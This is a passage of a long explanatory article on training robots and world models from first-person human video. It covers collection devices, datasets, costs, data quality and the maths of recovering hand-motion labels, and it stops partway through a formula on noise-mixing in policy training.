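# Training robots and world models on first-person human video: what has been demonstrated and what remains open

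## What egocentric video is and why robots are trained on it

Egocentric video is filmed from the point of view of a person wearing a camera, usually on the head, on the chest or in a pair of glasses. Robotics companies and laboratories train robots on it because it shows hands doing ordinary work on ordinary objects, and they have few other records of such work. The industry turned to this footage at the end of 2025, according to Yang's CNN report *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*.

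*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, describes a sewing-machine operator under the pseudonym Zhang Li. Her factory gave workers a headlamp-like device with a small camera at the front, and pays them an extra 10 yuan for each hour they wear it. Zhang does the same job as before, while the camera records her spreading, folding and stitching cloth. Once a data company has cleaned and annotated the footage, a robotics developer can train on it. In Karur, in southern India, Kannagi Periyasaamy wears a GoPro on her head while she folds and packs aprons. She explains in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) that the robots are supposed to learn how to fold the aprons, package them and do the quality check.

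A good deal has to happen between that footage and a robot that packs aprons, and the field has its own vocabulary for it.

### The basic terms

A robot's *embodiment* is its particular body, including its joints, hands, sensors and cameras. A human counts as one embodiment and each robot model as another. Engineers describe an arm or hand by its *degrees of freedom* (DoF), the number of independent ways it can move. A gripper that only opens and closes has one. The robot in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has two arms with 7 DoF each and two hands with 22 each, for a total of 58. Zhang's hands differ from robot hands like these in shape, in how they move and in how they look on camera. Researchers call these differences together the *embodiment gap*.

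The *policy* is the model that turns what the robot senses into movements. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes it as π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, g, cₜ), where aₜ is the action at time t and o≤ₜ is everything the robot has observed up to then, including camera images and readings from its own joints. The task specification g is typically a sentence or a picture of the goal, and cₜ is optional context, such as a demonstration given to the robot on the spot.

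Developers commonly train a policy by *imitation learning*. They feed the model recorded moments of a task and adjust it until its output comes close to the movement the demonstrator made at each moment, which is called the *action label*. In *teleoperation*, a person steers the robot by remote control while the system logs images and commands together, so the labels are recorded automatically. Zhang's headlamp records only images, so software has to estimate her hand movements from the pixels. Each estimate is called a *pseudo-label*, and even a perfect one would describe the movement of a human hand, not a robot's.

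Several kinds of model can learn from such data. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. One example is *GR00T N1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, which adds a part that generates actions to a model that already relates images to text. A *world model* predicts how a scene will change. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, NVIDIA's DreamDojo takes motor commands and generates video of what would follow, so it cannot control a robot on its own. A *world-action model* (WAM) predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together. NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a WAM, in November 2026. It was trained on 402,730 hours of head-camera video and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026).

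Training usually runs in stages. *Pretraining* uses broad data, *mid-training* uses a small dataset that matches the robot, and *post-training* uses data from the target task. Zheng and colleagues pretrained on 20,854 hours of human video, mid-trained on about 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings in matched tabletop scenes, and post-trained on at most 100 robot demonstrations per task. Human video comes first because it covers many scenes, objects and ways of handling them. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining benefits from this coverage, while post-training benefits from data aligned with the specific robot's body.

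Validation loss and success rate measure different things. *Validation loss* is the model's prediction error on recordings held back from training, and it can be calculated without running a robot. *Success rate* is the share of robot trials in which the robot completes the whole task. Someone has to lay out the objects, run the robot and reset the scene for each trial, so the samples are small. Zheng and colleagues ran ten trials per trained policy on most of their tasks. Low average error does not guarantee success, because a policy can be nearly right for a minute and wrong in the half second when the needle meets the cloth. Some papers also report a completion score, which gives credit for finishing part of a task and is therefore usually higher than the success rate. 易 reports that GR00T 2 rose from 50% to 70% on 72 tasks as NVIDIA added its human video, but these figures are average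 progress through a task, not success rates.

### The shortage of robot data

Language models could be trained on text that people had already put on the web for other reasons. ChatGPT learned from hundreds of billions of those words, as Yang notes, but robot developers have no comparable ready-made library. *Project Go-Big*, an announcement from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, says there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors."

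Recordings of robot actions have to be made deliberately. Each hour of data requires a robot, a trained operator for the full hour, a staged scene and maintenance. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, also cites wear, safety and the time it takes to reset the scene, according to The Decoder. These efforts produce few hours of data. DROID, a public dataset, took 50 collectors 12 months and contains 350 hours as listed by Ma and colleagues, or about seven published hours per collector. AgiBot World reached 2,976 hours with 100 robots.

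Ma and colleagues estimate that all public teleoperation data amounts to about 20,000 hours, which is what ten people work in a year. They also list one collection of about 35,000 hours, but it includes simulated movements. Micro1, a Californian company that pays people to film their housework, told Yang that it receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month.

The 20,000 hours also come from robots with different arms, hands, sensors and control systems, and *GR00T N1* describes the result as separate "data islands". For example, a recording of a two-finger gripper on a fixed bench is of limited use for training a humanoid with jointed fingers. Developers can also generate practice in simulation, which is inexpensive, but Yang reports that it generally works less well for tasks that involve contact with physical objects, such as picking up a glass.

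Zhang's headlamp camera adds little cost, since she would have sewn the garment anyway. The viewpoint also helps. A head camera keeps the hands and the object close and in frame, shows the order of the steps, and records roughly what a camera in a robot's head would. Figure argues that this gives humanoids a structural advantage, since their viewpoint and joints resemble a person's. People also move through more of the world than bench-mounted robots do. When Ma and colleagues compared about two hours of each kind of data, the human video covered a wider working space and more verb-object combinations.

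Text contains the next word that a language model learns to predict, but the video of Zhang sewing doesn't contain the robot movements that a policy has to output. Wang and colleagues say that human video leaves the control problem "underspecified" because human and robot hands differ, the cameras sit in different places, and images alone cannot fully determine the forces involved. World models avoid part of this difficulty because they learn to predict the next frame, which is in the video. Their developers still have to connect the predicted frames to motor commands.

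Hours are also a poor measure of experience. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that playing one clip a hundred thousand times would add many hours but barely any information. A week of video of Zhang stitching the same seam has a similar problem. The data argument shows that robotics needs another source of experience and that human video is plentiful, but only experiments can show whether that video is the right kind of experience.

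### From recognising actions to copying them

The early large collections of egocentric video were used for computer vision. EPIC-KITCHENS recorded people in their kitchens, and Ego4D gathered 3,670 hours from 931 wearers in nine countries. Researchers used them to train models that recognise what the wearer is doing or anticipate what comes next, and the labels suit those tasks. Ego4D's annotations for anticipation pair a verb with a noun, such as "cut" and "carrot", but don't record how the wrist or fingers move. Robotics groups have had to work around the missing motion data. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) turns the verb-noun pairs into written instructions, and *Ego Guidance* (2026) treats all of Ego4D as video without actions.

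In 2022, R3M used human video to train a network that condenses an image into a compact description, known as visual features, which a robot policy can take as input. The policy still learned its movements from robot data. In 2024, EgoMimic used the demonstrators' hand movements as training targets. That step matters most for what follows because the robot is now meant to reproduce the motion of the person in the video.

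Both approaches are still in use. Wang and colleagues sort current methods into four families by what they take from the video. The first converts the video into demonstrations in the robot's format, the second extracts readable signals that guide the policy, the third learns visual features as R3M does, and the fourth learns compact codes for motion and change without any measured movements.

### Three claims

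Advocates of egocentric video make claims of very different sizes, and evidence for the smallest does little for the others.

The *manipulation claim* is that egocentric video makes robots better at handling objects and reduces the robot data they need. Ma and colleagues write that pretraining on it "can lead to superior performance" compared with pretraining on teleoperated robots. *HumanEgo* (2026), whose method trains a policy on minutes of human video and no robot data, calls such video a "potentially superior" source. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, make the more careful claim that human demonstrations "dramatically amplify" the effectiveness of robot data but do not replace it. These positions differ on how much teleoperation a developer can drop. Ma and colleagues still use robot demonstrations for post-training, so of the three, only *HumanEgo* proposes to do without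 them. In principle, the manipulation claim is easy to test by training two policies that differ only in their pretraining data and comparing how often each succeeds on a robot.

The *generality claim* is that enough of this video will lead to a general-purpose robot, one that can work in shops, offices and homes. Build AI, a start-up that collects footage from factory workers, gave its purpose in a December 2025 filing as "to accelerate the development of general purpose robots" (quoted in Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*). NVIDIA (2026) released its GR00T N1.7 model on the premise that "human data is the most scalable source of robot intelligence." Figure describes a path to "human-level intelligence in the home" that it says requires robots to learn from the world at scale. Strictly, Figure is claiming that such learning is necessary, whereas the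 generality claim is that it is sufficient or nearly so. All three companies have a commercial interest in the generality claim.

The generality claim needs evidence about unfamiliar places and tasks, and about failure rates, which a higher average on known tasks does not supply. A robot could improve on every task in a laboratory's test set and still be useless in a kitchen it has never seen, or work there too unreliably for anyone to want it. Alexander Verl, who chairs research at the International Federation of Robotics, told Yang that robots fold T-shirts successfully about 70 or 80% of the time, and that his industrial partners have no use for that level of reliability.

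The *grounding claim* is about AI in general more than robots. Grounding is the connection between words or internal symbols and the things and events they refer to. The claim is that first-person records of physical activity would give a model an understanding of the world that text and web images cannot. *PhysBrain*, a 2025 paper that *EXE* (2026) cites, comes close to this claim in its subtitle, which presents human egocentric data "as a bridge from vision language models to physical intelligence." But "physical intelligence" can mean either skill or understanding. Prathosh A.P., a professor at the Indian Institute of Science, was similarly ambiguous when he told NPR to think of today's AIs as "brains without a body." The remark sounds like it is about understanding, but he went on to talk about motor skills, which puts him closer to the manipulation claim.

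Robot trials alone cannot show whether training on egocentric video improves a model's understanding of the physical world, because a policy may fold aprons very well without understanding the word "fold" any better than before. The relevant test compares two models that differ only in whether they trained on egocentric video. Both answer questions about the physical world that neither has seen, with no robot involved.

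## How the video is collected, what it costs and how much exists

Zhang Li's headlamp holds one small camera and is about the simplest device in use. Other devices also measure distance, track each finger or film from the wrist. These additions make an hour of video more useful to a robot developer, but usually harder or more expensive to collect.

### What each device records

The cheapest set-up is a phone on a head strap. Nikita Sadhnani of BergLabs, a company that checks and labels such footage, says in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* that a low-end Android phone and a headband are often enough. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection system built around an iPhone's ultrawide camera, which films at 30 frames a second. Software on a server later estimates the position of the head and of 21 points on each hand. The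 video does not record depth, so distance is uncertain, and a small hand near the lens looks the same as a large hand further away.

Punamiya and colleagues used Meta's Project Aria glasses, which weigh 75 grams, for the part of their dataset that university laboratories recorded. The glasses have a wide colour camera and two monochrome side cameras. The side cameras keep the hands in view after they leave the colour camera's view, and help software track the wearer's head through the room. *EgoKit* (Yu, Murat and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that Aria glasses are hard to get.

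A mixed-reality headset can track the hands while it films. For *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded people with the Apple Vision Pro, which tracked every joint of each hand. Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCap-10k*, object that a dataset made this way keeps the headset's original hand tracking, because nobody can rerun it with better software without the raw images from all the cameras. The objection is valid, although Hughes and colleagues are promoting a rival device. Headset makers also restrict what outsiders can record. Yu and colleagues found that the Vision Pro requires special permission for raw camera access and cannot record two external cameras at once. With the Meta Quest 3 and PICO 4 Ultra, they could record video, head position and 26 joints per hand together.

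The rival RoboCap is a 250-gram hat with six synchronised cameras and two motion sensors. Four of the cameras form two pairs, so software can calculate distance from the difference between each pair's images. According to Hughes and colleagues, a one-pixel error changes the calculated distance to an object 65 cm away by about a centimetre, roughly the margin a simple gripper has when it grasps something. The hats also bend with use, which typically rotates the paired cameras by about half a degree relative to each other. The resulting depth errors reach one or two centimetres, so the group recalculates the camera angles for every recording session.

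Even six cameras on a hat lose sight of fingers that have closed around an object. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that customers of Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up that sells first-person video, ask for wrist footage because it shows exactly when a hand touches something. The company's camera weighs under 45 grams and clips to a mount on the head, chest or wrist. Yu and colleagues assembled two wrist cameras with mounts, a head strap and a USB hub for about $151, not counting the phone or headset that does the recording. They say commercial rigs can cost thousands of dollars.

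Gloves and body-worn trackers measure the hand without a camera view of it, and some gloves also record touch or force. According to Yu and colleagues, the small matched dataset that Zheng and colleagues used for mid-training was collected with Vive trackers and Manus gloves. Hughes and colleagues note that gloves change how people use their hands, and The Business Times describes gloves as more expensive and harder to deploy than a phone on a headband. Optical motion capture is accurate to the millimetre, but it works only inside a space fitted with tracking cameras. HOT3D, a dataset collected this way, has 14 hours of egocentric video.

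It is not clear how much of this precision a robot needs. Yu and colleagues recorded people placing a cube on a tray with the PICO headset and trained policies on 20 or 40 of those demonstrations, following the *HumanEgo* method. In simulation, the policies succeeded in 60 to 74% of 100 new layouts, about as often as policies trained on Aria recordings. This is encouraging for the use of consumer headsets, but placing a cube on a tray requires little precision, and the results could differ for sewing or soldering. Hughes and colleagues themselves call the value of precise labels at scale an open question.

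### What the public datasets contain

Public datasets range from a few hundred hours of video with carefully tracked hands to the million hours in *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026), gathered largely from the web. Build AI, the start-up that films factory workers, published *Egocentric-100k* (2025) with the files sorted by factory and worker. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours from the Human-1M collection, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

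| Dataset | Hours | Setting and device | Labels and licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoDex | 829 | 194 tabletop tasks; Apple Vision Pro | Tracked head and hands, text | Hoque and colleagues |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 240 scenes; Aria glasses, phones, custom rigs | Head and hand poses, text | Punamiya and colleagues |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | Daily life, 931 wearers; consumer cameras | Text, no 3D hand poses | Ma and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues |
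| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | Paid work in 11 countries; six-camera hat | Head and hand poses, text; CC BY 4.0 | Hughes and colleagues |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | 10,000 of a planned 100,000 | Homes, shops, industry; head and wrist cameras | Hand and body poses | Hughes and colleagues |
| Human-1M, public part | 100,000 | People at work; head cameras | Licence allows commercial use | Infobae |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Factories, 14,228 workers; single-camera glasses | Lens data per worker, no 3D poses; Apache 2.0 | Ma and colleagues, Build AI |
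| HumanNet | 1,000,000, of which over 800,000 egocentric | Mostly web video, first- and third-person | Estimated hand and body poses, captions | Deng and Zhou, Ma and colleagues |

The hours in this table can't be added up, because some collections include others. Deng and Zhou's HumanNet includes existing open datasets, and some of the human video that Zheng and colleagues used comes from earlier releases. A still larger factory release may exist. *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a blog post from Labellerr, which sells data annotation, reports that Build AI released a million hours in April 2026. Hughes and colleagues, writing in November, put the series at "tens of thousands of hours or more", which neither confirms nor rules out that release.

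Unlike the other datasets, HumanNet consists largely of video found online. Deng and Zhou searched video platforms by keyword and channel, removed duplicates and poor footage, cut the rest into clips, and used software to estimate poses and write captions. They also added some recordings of their own. The dataset covers far more kinds of activity than any camera programme, including sport and a category for game characters, but much of this has little to do with handling objects. For most of the web footage, nobody can check which lens was used or how far the hands were from the camera.

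Purpose-made datasets are less varied than their size suggests. Sewing and stitching make up 14.9% of RoboCap-10k and farming 10.7%, while household activity is largely absent. About two thirds of the dataset's hours come from India and the Philippines. EgoDex includes everyday household objects, but always on a table. A developer of home robots would have to combine several of these datasets. *Zeva-Ego* (2026), for example, trains on all of EgoDex and EgoVerse.

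Task counts are a poor guide to variety. Punamiya and colleagues report 1,965 tasks and Hughes and colleagues report 2,000, but Hughes and colleagues used software to sort written captions into 2,000 clusters and counted each cluster as a task. Sorting the captions more finely would have produced a higher count from the same video.

The number of people is easier to interpret. Dividing hours by wearers gives about 40 minutes per person in EgoVerse and seven hours in Egocentric-100K. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) falls in between at about four hours. Seven hours is roughly one shift, so Egocentric-100K covers many people, though all of them work in factories. Its range of movements depends on how many of the 14,228 workers did the same job at neighbouring stations.

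### What companies say they have

Most new footage goes to private buyers, and almost all figures for its volume come from the sellers. Yang reports that Micro1 collects 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. That is about 40 hours a month per person, which fits the company's requirement that contractors submit at least 10 hours a week. The total is therefore plausible as a count of submitted video, but it gives little indication of how much of that video Micro1 can sell.

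Memories.ai claims a much faster start. It told Shao that its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a test phase, and that it aims to pass 10 million by March 2027. At Micro1's rate of 40 hours a month per person, recording a million hours in a month would take 25,000 contributors.

The Chinese retailer JD announced in April 2026 that it would gather 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, according to 易. If all 600,000 take part, the target averages under 17 hours per person. Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, says its portable devices have already produced over a million hours.

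Figure reports the number of clips instead of hours. It opened Index, a platform that pays people to film chores, in August 2026, and by October Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, reported a total of 37.5 million uploaded videos from 112 countries. That would be 625,000 hours if the average clip lasts one minute, or over three million if it lasts five.

Training runs are a somewhat better measure, because the developer has at least processed and used the video. NVIDIA trained DreamDojo on 44,000 hours and, later the same year, GR00T 2 on about nine times as much. Dyna Robotics (2026) says in a press release that it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours and aims for 10 million next. Demand for processing has also grown. 조 (2026) reports in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* that one American customer of the video-analysis company Twelve Labs was asking for at least 7.3 million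 hours of analysis a year by September.

Private companies have probably recorded several million hours of video. Excluding HumanNet, hundreds of thousands of hours are available for anyone to download. A more exact estimate would be unreliable. 易 found no authoritative statistics on how much of this data is actually sold, and Sadhnani says buyers worry that sellers pass on the same footage more than once despite exclusivity agreements, which would allow two companies to count the same hour.

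### How much of an hour is usable

Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the data company Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. The Indonesian outsourcing company MyRobin checks recordings for poor lighting, hidden hands and idle time, and may ask the worker to film again. 易 tried Mifeng's platform in October, wiping tables and doing similar chores for about half an hour, and the reviewers accepted a little over 20 minutes.

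Even after a batch passes that review, the customer can return it because the tasks are wrong or the movement data is incomplete. By then the supplier has already paid for filming and processing. 易 describes separate tallies for the hours a person records, the hours the platform approves and the hours the customer accepts. When a company announces a million hours, the figure is hard to interpret unless the company says which tally it is quoting.

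Albert Causo, chief executive of Hand Plus Robotics in Singapore, gives a far lower figure, arguing that an hour of raw footage may contain five minutes or less that a robot can use. In his view, vision mostly tells a robot where an object is, how to approach it and whether the task is finished, so the robot learns little from the long stretches in which the hands are working by feel. This is an executive's estimate from an interview, with no measurement behind it, and developers of world models would dispute it because they train on the whole clip. Still, the 50% figure doesn't account for the fact that a perfectly lit hour can contain almost no new information.

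Michael Cho, chief executive of the camera maker Frodobots, told The Business Times that after a few days of filming on an assembly line there may be little new left to collect. He says the footage lacks entropy, meaning useful variation. Factories deliberately keep the part, the lighting, the tool and the order of the steps the same. After training on a thousand of Zhang's seams, a model can already predict the images and the path of her hands, so another seam changes it very little. A cook, by contrast, may have to deal with a different pan, a wet counter or an onion that rolls away, and the video shows how a person recovers.

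Buyers ask for that kind of variety, including different tools, lighting, places and mistakes. Shawn Shen, who runs Memories.ai, told Shao that two people making coffee in different kitchens are worth recording even though the task is the same. Rajalingam makes a similar point about kitchens and broomsticks in India and the United States. He says some of his customers pay more for American footage because they expect to sell their first robots there. Repeated footage still has some value to a manufacturer that wants a robot for one station.

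### What it costs

Manish Agarwal, whose Bengaluru company Humyn Labs collects and prepares robot training data, told The Business Times that the price of raw egocentric video had fallen within a year from $6–10 an hour to about $2–3. That is less than the $5–20 an hour that Yang reports for people who film as a job. Sellers can probably charge so little only when a factory or restaurant already employs the wearer, who gets a small supplement for wearing the camera.

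Prices for prepared data are higher. In China, according to 易, an hour recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan and an hour of teleoperation for 500 to 1,000. The lower range covers portable devices of all kinds, so it is not purely a price for head-camera video. It does allow a rough calculation for a collection the size of the one behind GR00T 2:

| 400,000 hours of | Price per hour | Total |
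|---|---|---|
| Recording without a robot | 100–300 yuan | 40–120 million yuan |
| Teleoperation | 500–1,000 yuan | 200–400 million yuan |

At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is $6–17 million against $29–57 million. Human recordings are 1.7 to 10 times cheaper, depending on the actual prices. NVIDIA has not said what it paid, and a buyer of that size would presumably negotiate.

The Chinese price already includes some preparation. 易 lists equipment, finding sites, managing people, cleaning, annotation and quality checks among the costs that sellers have to recover. Customers who need precise hand movements pay more for further processing, such as a 3D reconstruction of the hand. Agarwal's $2–3 an hour covers none of this. At that price 400,000 hours would cost $0.8–1.2 million, but the buyer would still have to trim the footage, label it, remove identifying details and convert it into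 a format that a model can train on. If half of it proved unusable, as at Objectways, each usable hour would cost $4–6 before labelling.

If only five minutes of each prepared hour are useful, as Causo's figure implies, a useful hour costs between 1,200 and 3,600 yuan, more than an hour of teleoperation. This comparison overstates the relative cost of human video because it ignores the dead time in teleoperation. In the samples that Ma and colleagues compared, the robot recordings had more idle time than the human ones. However, teleoperated recordings also come with exact action labels.

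The cost advantage therefore depends mostly on how much a robot can learn from an hour of each kind. Suppliers currently charge by the hour, but 易 expects buyers to ask how much a given number of hours raises the success rate on a task, and how much robot data it saves them from collecting.

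## How actions are recovered from video

Mistakes in the pseudo-labels end up in the training data, so it matters how software produces them. Suppose a clip shows someone reaching for a bottle and unscrewing the cap. Before a policy can learn these movements, a developer needs to know where the hand was in each frame, how the fingers bent, what the person was doing and which robot movements match most closely.

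### Placing the hand in the room

The camera moves with the wearer's head, so the software has to estimate the camera's path. Zheng and colleagues use SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which follows fixed details, such as the corner of the counter, from frame to frame. It uses their shifts in the image to calculate where they are and how the camera moved. This gives a camera pose Tₜ for each frame t, meaning the camera's position and orientation in coordinates fixed to the room.

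Other software finds the hand. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Ego-0*, track the outline of each hand through the clip and then run HaMeR, a program that fits a 3D hand model to a single image. Zheng and colleagues describe a hand by 21 keypoints, usually the wrist and four points along each of the five digits. Each keypoint has a pose relative to the camera, and Hₜ is the pose of the wrist. Multiplying the two poses gives the wrist's pose in the room:

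Wₜ = Tₜ Hₜ

Each pose is a matrix, and multiplying the matrices chains the poses together, from the room to the camera and from the camera to the wrist. In a one-dimensional example, the hand moves 5 cm to the right while the head moves 10 cm to the left.

| Position in cm, counted to the right | Camera in the room | Hand relative to camera | Hand in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 0 | 30 | 30 |
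| Later frame | −10 | 45 | 35 |
| Change | −10 | +15 | +5 |

If a hand moves 5 cm forward while the head moves 10 cm back, the hand moves 15 cm relative to the head-mounted camera. Adding the camera's own movement recovers the true 5 cm. Turning the head by 10 degrees also makes a motionless hand 50 cm away appear to move almost 9 cm.

HaMeR processes each frame separately, so the reconstructed hand can jump between frames. Li and colleagues therefore adjust the hand's whole path so that it matches the images and changes speed smoothly. They penalise the quantity pₜ₊₁ − 2pₜ + pₜ₋₁, where p is the hand's position. This quantity is zero when the hand moves at constant velocity and large when its velocity changes abruptly.

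### Describing the movement

The wrist's position in somebody else's kitchen is of no use to a robot. Zheng and colleagues instead describe the arm's motion relative to where the wrist started:

ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

Here W₀ is the wrist pose at the start of a *chunk*, a short run of movements that the policy predicts in one go. (Their text speaks of motion between consecutive timesteps, but the formula compares every pose with the first one in the chunk.)

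The inverse removes the arbitrary choice of room coordinates. If the SLAM software had put its zero point two metres further left, the hand positions in the table would be 230 and 235, and the movement would still be 5 cm. With full poses, a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same matrix G, which then cancels:

(GW₀)⁻¹ (GWₜ) = W₀⁻¹ G⁻¹ G Wₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

The same reach therefore gets the same label in any kitchen, whichever way the wearer was facing. Zheng and colleagues control their robot's arms with the same kind of relative command.

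Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, also measure from the starting position but use different axes. Writing p for the wrist's position, R for its orientation and C₀ for the orientation of the camera in the first frame, their labels are:

Δpₜ = C₀ᵀ (pₜ − p₀)

ΔRₜ = C₀ᵀ Rₜ R₀ᵀ C₀

Multiplying out the formula of Zheng and colleagues gives R₀ᵀ (pₜ − p₀) for the change in position, which differs from Yuan and colleagues' version only in using the wrist's starting axes instead of the camera's. If the hand moves 10 cm directly away from the camera, Yuan and colleagues record 10 cm of depth however the person holds the hand. Zheng and colleagues record the same movement as running along the fingers if they start out pointing away from the camera, and sideways across the palm if the hand starts out turned by 90 degrees.

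Labels in camera axes match the image the policy receives. Li and colleagues use camera axes for this reason, and convert the output back using the known position of the robot's camera. With camera axes, though, the same movement gets different numbers depending on whether the wearer looks down at the counter or straight ahead. Wrist axes avoid this, but the policy then has to infer from the image which way the hand is pointing.

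### Cutting, captioning and filtering

A long kitchen recording contains many actions, but much of the footage shows none. Yuan and colleagues cut recordings into clips that each show one complete action with a recognisable goal and a visible end. A clip of someone opening a bottle, for example, would run until the cap is off. A vision-language model then writes a detailed caption for each clip.

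Cutting recordings into complete clips and captioning them in detail both helped in tests. Models trained on uncut recordings with detailed annotations, or on clips with captions reduced to one verb and one noun, predicted wrist movements on held-out robot data less accurately than models trained on complete, fully captioned clips. This is probably because a caption like "unscrew the cap of the water bottle" is much more useful for predicting the movement when the clip starts with the reach and ends with the cap in the hand.

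Li and colleagues apply some filters before they reconstruct the hands, to save computing. They drop clips shorter than 4 seconds or longer than 30, and clips with a clearly visible face, which suggests that the camera is watching somebody else. The caption must contain a manipulation verb and an object. During reconstruction they drop hand tracks of fewer than 15 frames, and afterwards they remove:

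- recordings with missing or corrupted values
- clips in which neither hand moves much
- tracks that jump implausibly far in more than 5% of frames
- pairs of hands whose distance or timing makes no sense

Some clips are worth keeping even though part of a hand is missing. Yuan and colleagues mark each number in a label as valid or invalid and leave the invalid ones out of the training error, so a model can still learn the wrist's path from a clip where one fingertip's position is missing.

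Often, little footage remains after these steps. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours of raw human video and kept about 1,850, or 10%. By comparison, the data company Objectways counts half of the footage contractors submit as usable. Li and colleagues kept 217 of the 3,670 hours in Ego4D, although they may not have processed all of it. From EgoDex, which used headsets to track hands, they kept 777 of 829 hours. For a developer who needs action labels, an hour of video recorded for robot training can evidently be as useful as many hours of everyday footage.

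### Fitting the movement to a robot's hand

The wrist's path carries over to a robot arm fairly directly, but the fingers need retargeting. In a simple version of the calculation, k₁, k₂ and so on are the positions of the human fingertips relative to the wrist, and fᵢ(q) is where the robot's fingertip i would be with its joints at angles q. The software looks for the angles that minimise

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(q) − kᵢ‖²

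without bending any joint past its limits. Zheng and colleagues run an optimisation with such limits to convert the 21 keypoints into angles for a 22-DoF robot hand. They do this before pretraining, so the policy learns from the start in terms of joints that a robot has.

Even a perfectly tracked human hand pose may have no exact robot equivalent, because human and robot hands differ in palm size, finger proportions and joints (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *EgoForesight*). For example, a robot with a longer thumb than the person's has to bend its joints differently to put its fingertips in the right places, and it may then press on an object such as a cap from a different angle.

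Yuan and colleagues train models to predict the position and orientation of each fingertip relative to the wrist. A separate network converts these into joint angles only when the robot runs, so the training labels don't depend on one particular hand.

Li and colleagues simplify much further because their robots have grippers. They reduce the whole hand to one number, the distance from the thumb to the average position of three fingertips, and map the range from 4 to 10 cm onto the gripper's opening. If that distance barely changes during a clip, they record a neutral gripper state. This works for picking up the bottle, but the label could contain almost none of the finger motion used to unscrew the cap, because the thumb and fingers can roll around the cap while staying almost the same distance apart.

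### How errors get into the labels

Suppose the software has the camera's rotation right in the first frame but is 3 degrees off by the time the hand arrives at the bottle. For a hand 50 cm from the camera, the resulting shift is

2 × 50 cm × sin(1.5°) ≈ 2.6 cm

The relative formulas can't remove it because it affects only one of the two poses. (An identical error in both frames would mostly cancel, like the change of room coordinates above.)

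An error of 2.6 cm is tolerable for the reach, because the hand travels perhaps 40 cm, the label still points towards the bottle, and a policy with camera feedback can correct the last part of the approach. The same error is far too large for turning the cap, which is about 3 cm across, because the label places the turning motion almost entirely beside it. Averaging over many clips helps if the errors point in random directions, but a label this crude provides very little information about fine placement.

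Errors in the camera's rotation don't affect the finger angles, which are measured relative to the wrist. Occlusion is a bigger problem for finger labels. As the hand closes around the cap, the back of the hand hides the fingertips, so the software has to estimate their position from the parts it can see. The result may be a natural grip that differs from the one the person used.

A single camera also leaves distance uncertain. If the software's hand model is 10% wider than the real hand, it can match the image exactly when placed 55 cm from the camera instead of 50. This error is in the same direction in every frame of that person's video, unlike random jitter.

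Hand tracking also fails when the hand leaves the frame or moves too fast. Zhang and colleagues list occlusion and rapid motion as causes of tracking errors, and skilled finger work involves a lot of both. Filters catch many of these failures, but a strict filter therefore probably removes more footage of someone turning a cap than of someone reaching, leaving a cleaner dataset with less skilled finger work.

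### Giving doubtful labels less weight

One way to handle noisy labels is to keep them but limit their influence on training. Li and colleagues trained a policy on 4,535 hours of robot and simulation data and 1,479 hours of human video. They multiplied the training error on each part of a human label by a reliability weight, which was 1 for wrist position and 0.001 for wrist rotation and gripper opening. The human video therefore mainly affects where the policy moves the hand, and the policy learns to turn and grip almost entirely from the robot and simulation data.

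Two further factors lower the weight for datasets with poor tracking and for moments with implausible jumps. A jump of twice the dataset's threshold reduces the weight at that moment to about 0.22. The entire human part of the training error then counts a tenth as much as the robot part.

They tested the policy on 24 tabletop tasks in RoboCasa, a household simulator, with 50 attempts at each.

| Pretraining | Success rate |
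|---|---|
| Robot data only | 68.3% |
| Robot data and human video, all labels weighted equally | 69.2% |
| Robot data and human video, weighted by reliability | 72.8% |

Each figure comes from 1,200 attempts, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of two points. The 0.9-point gain from unweighted human video may therefore be due to chance. The 3.6-point gain from the weighting is more likely to be real, though not certain, and makes up most of the benefit of the human video. A developer who had tried only the unweighted version might have concluded that the video did not help.

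In a small trial, a policy trained on 34 robot demonstrations of sweeping cubes into a dustpan succeeded in one of ten attempts. Adding position labels from 419 human clips of the same task raised this to four in ten. The human hands had ranged over almost five times as much of the work surface, so the clips covered places the robot demonstrations had missed. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gain precisely, but it makes sense that position data would produce one. Li and colleagues say that better estimates of rotation and finger motion would let them use more of each label, and Yuan and colleagues also find that extra human video improves wrist position more than finger pose.

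Zhang and colleagues control how much of each label the model gets to see. Their policy generates a movement by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise. During training, it receives a mixture of the labelled action a and random noise ε,

x = (1 − τ)a + τε

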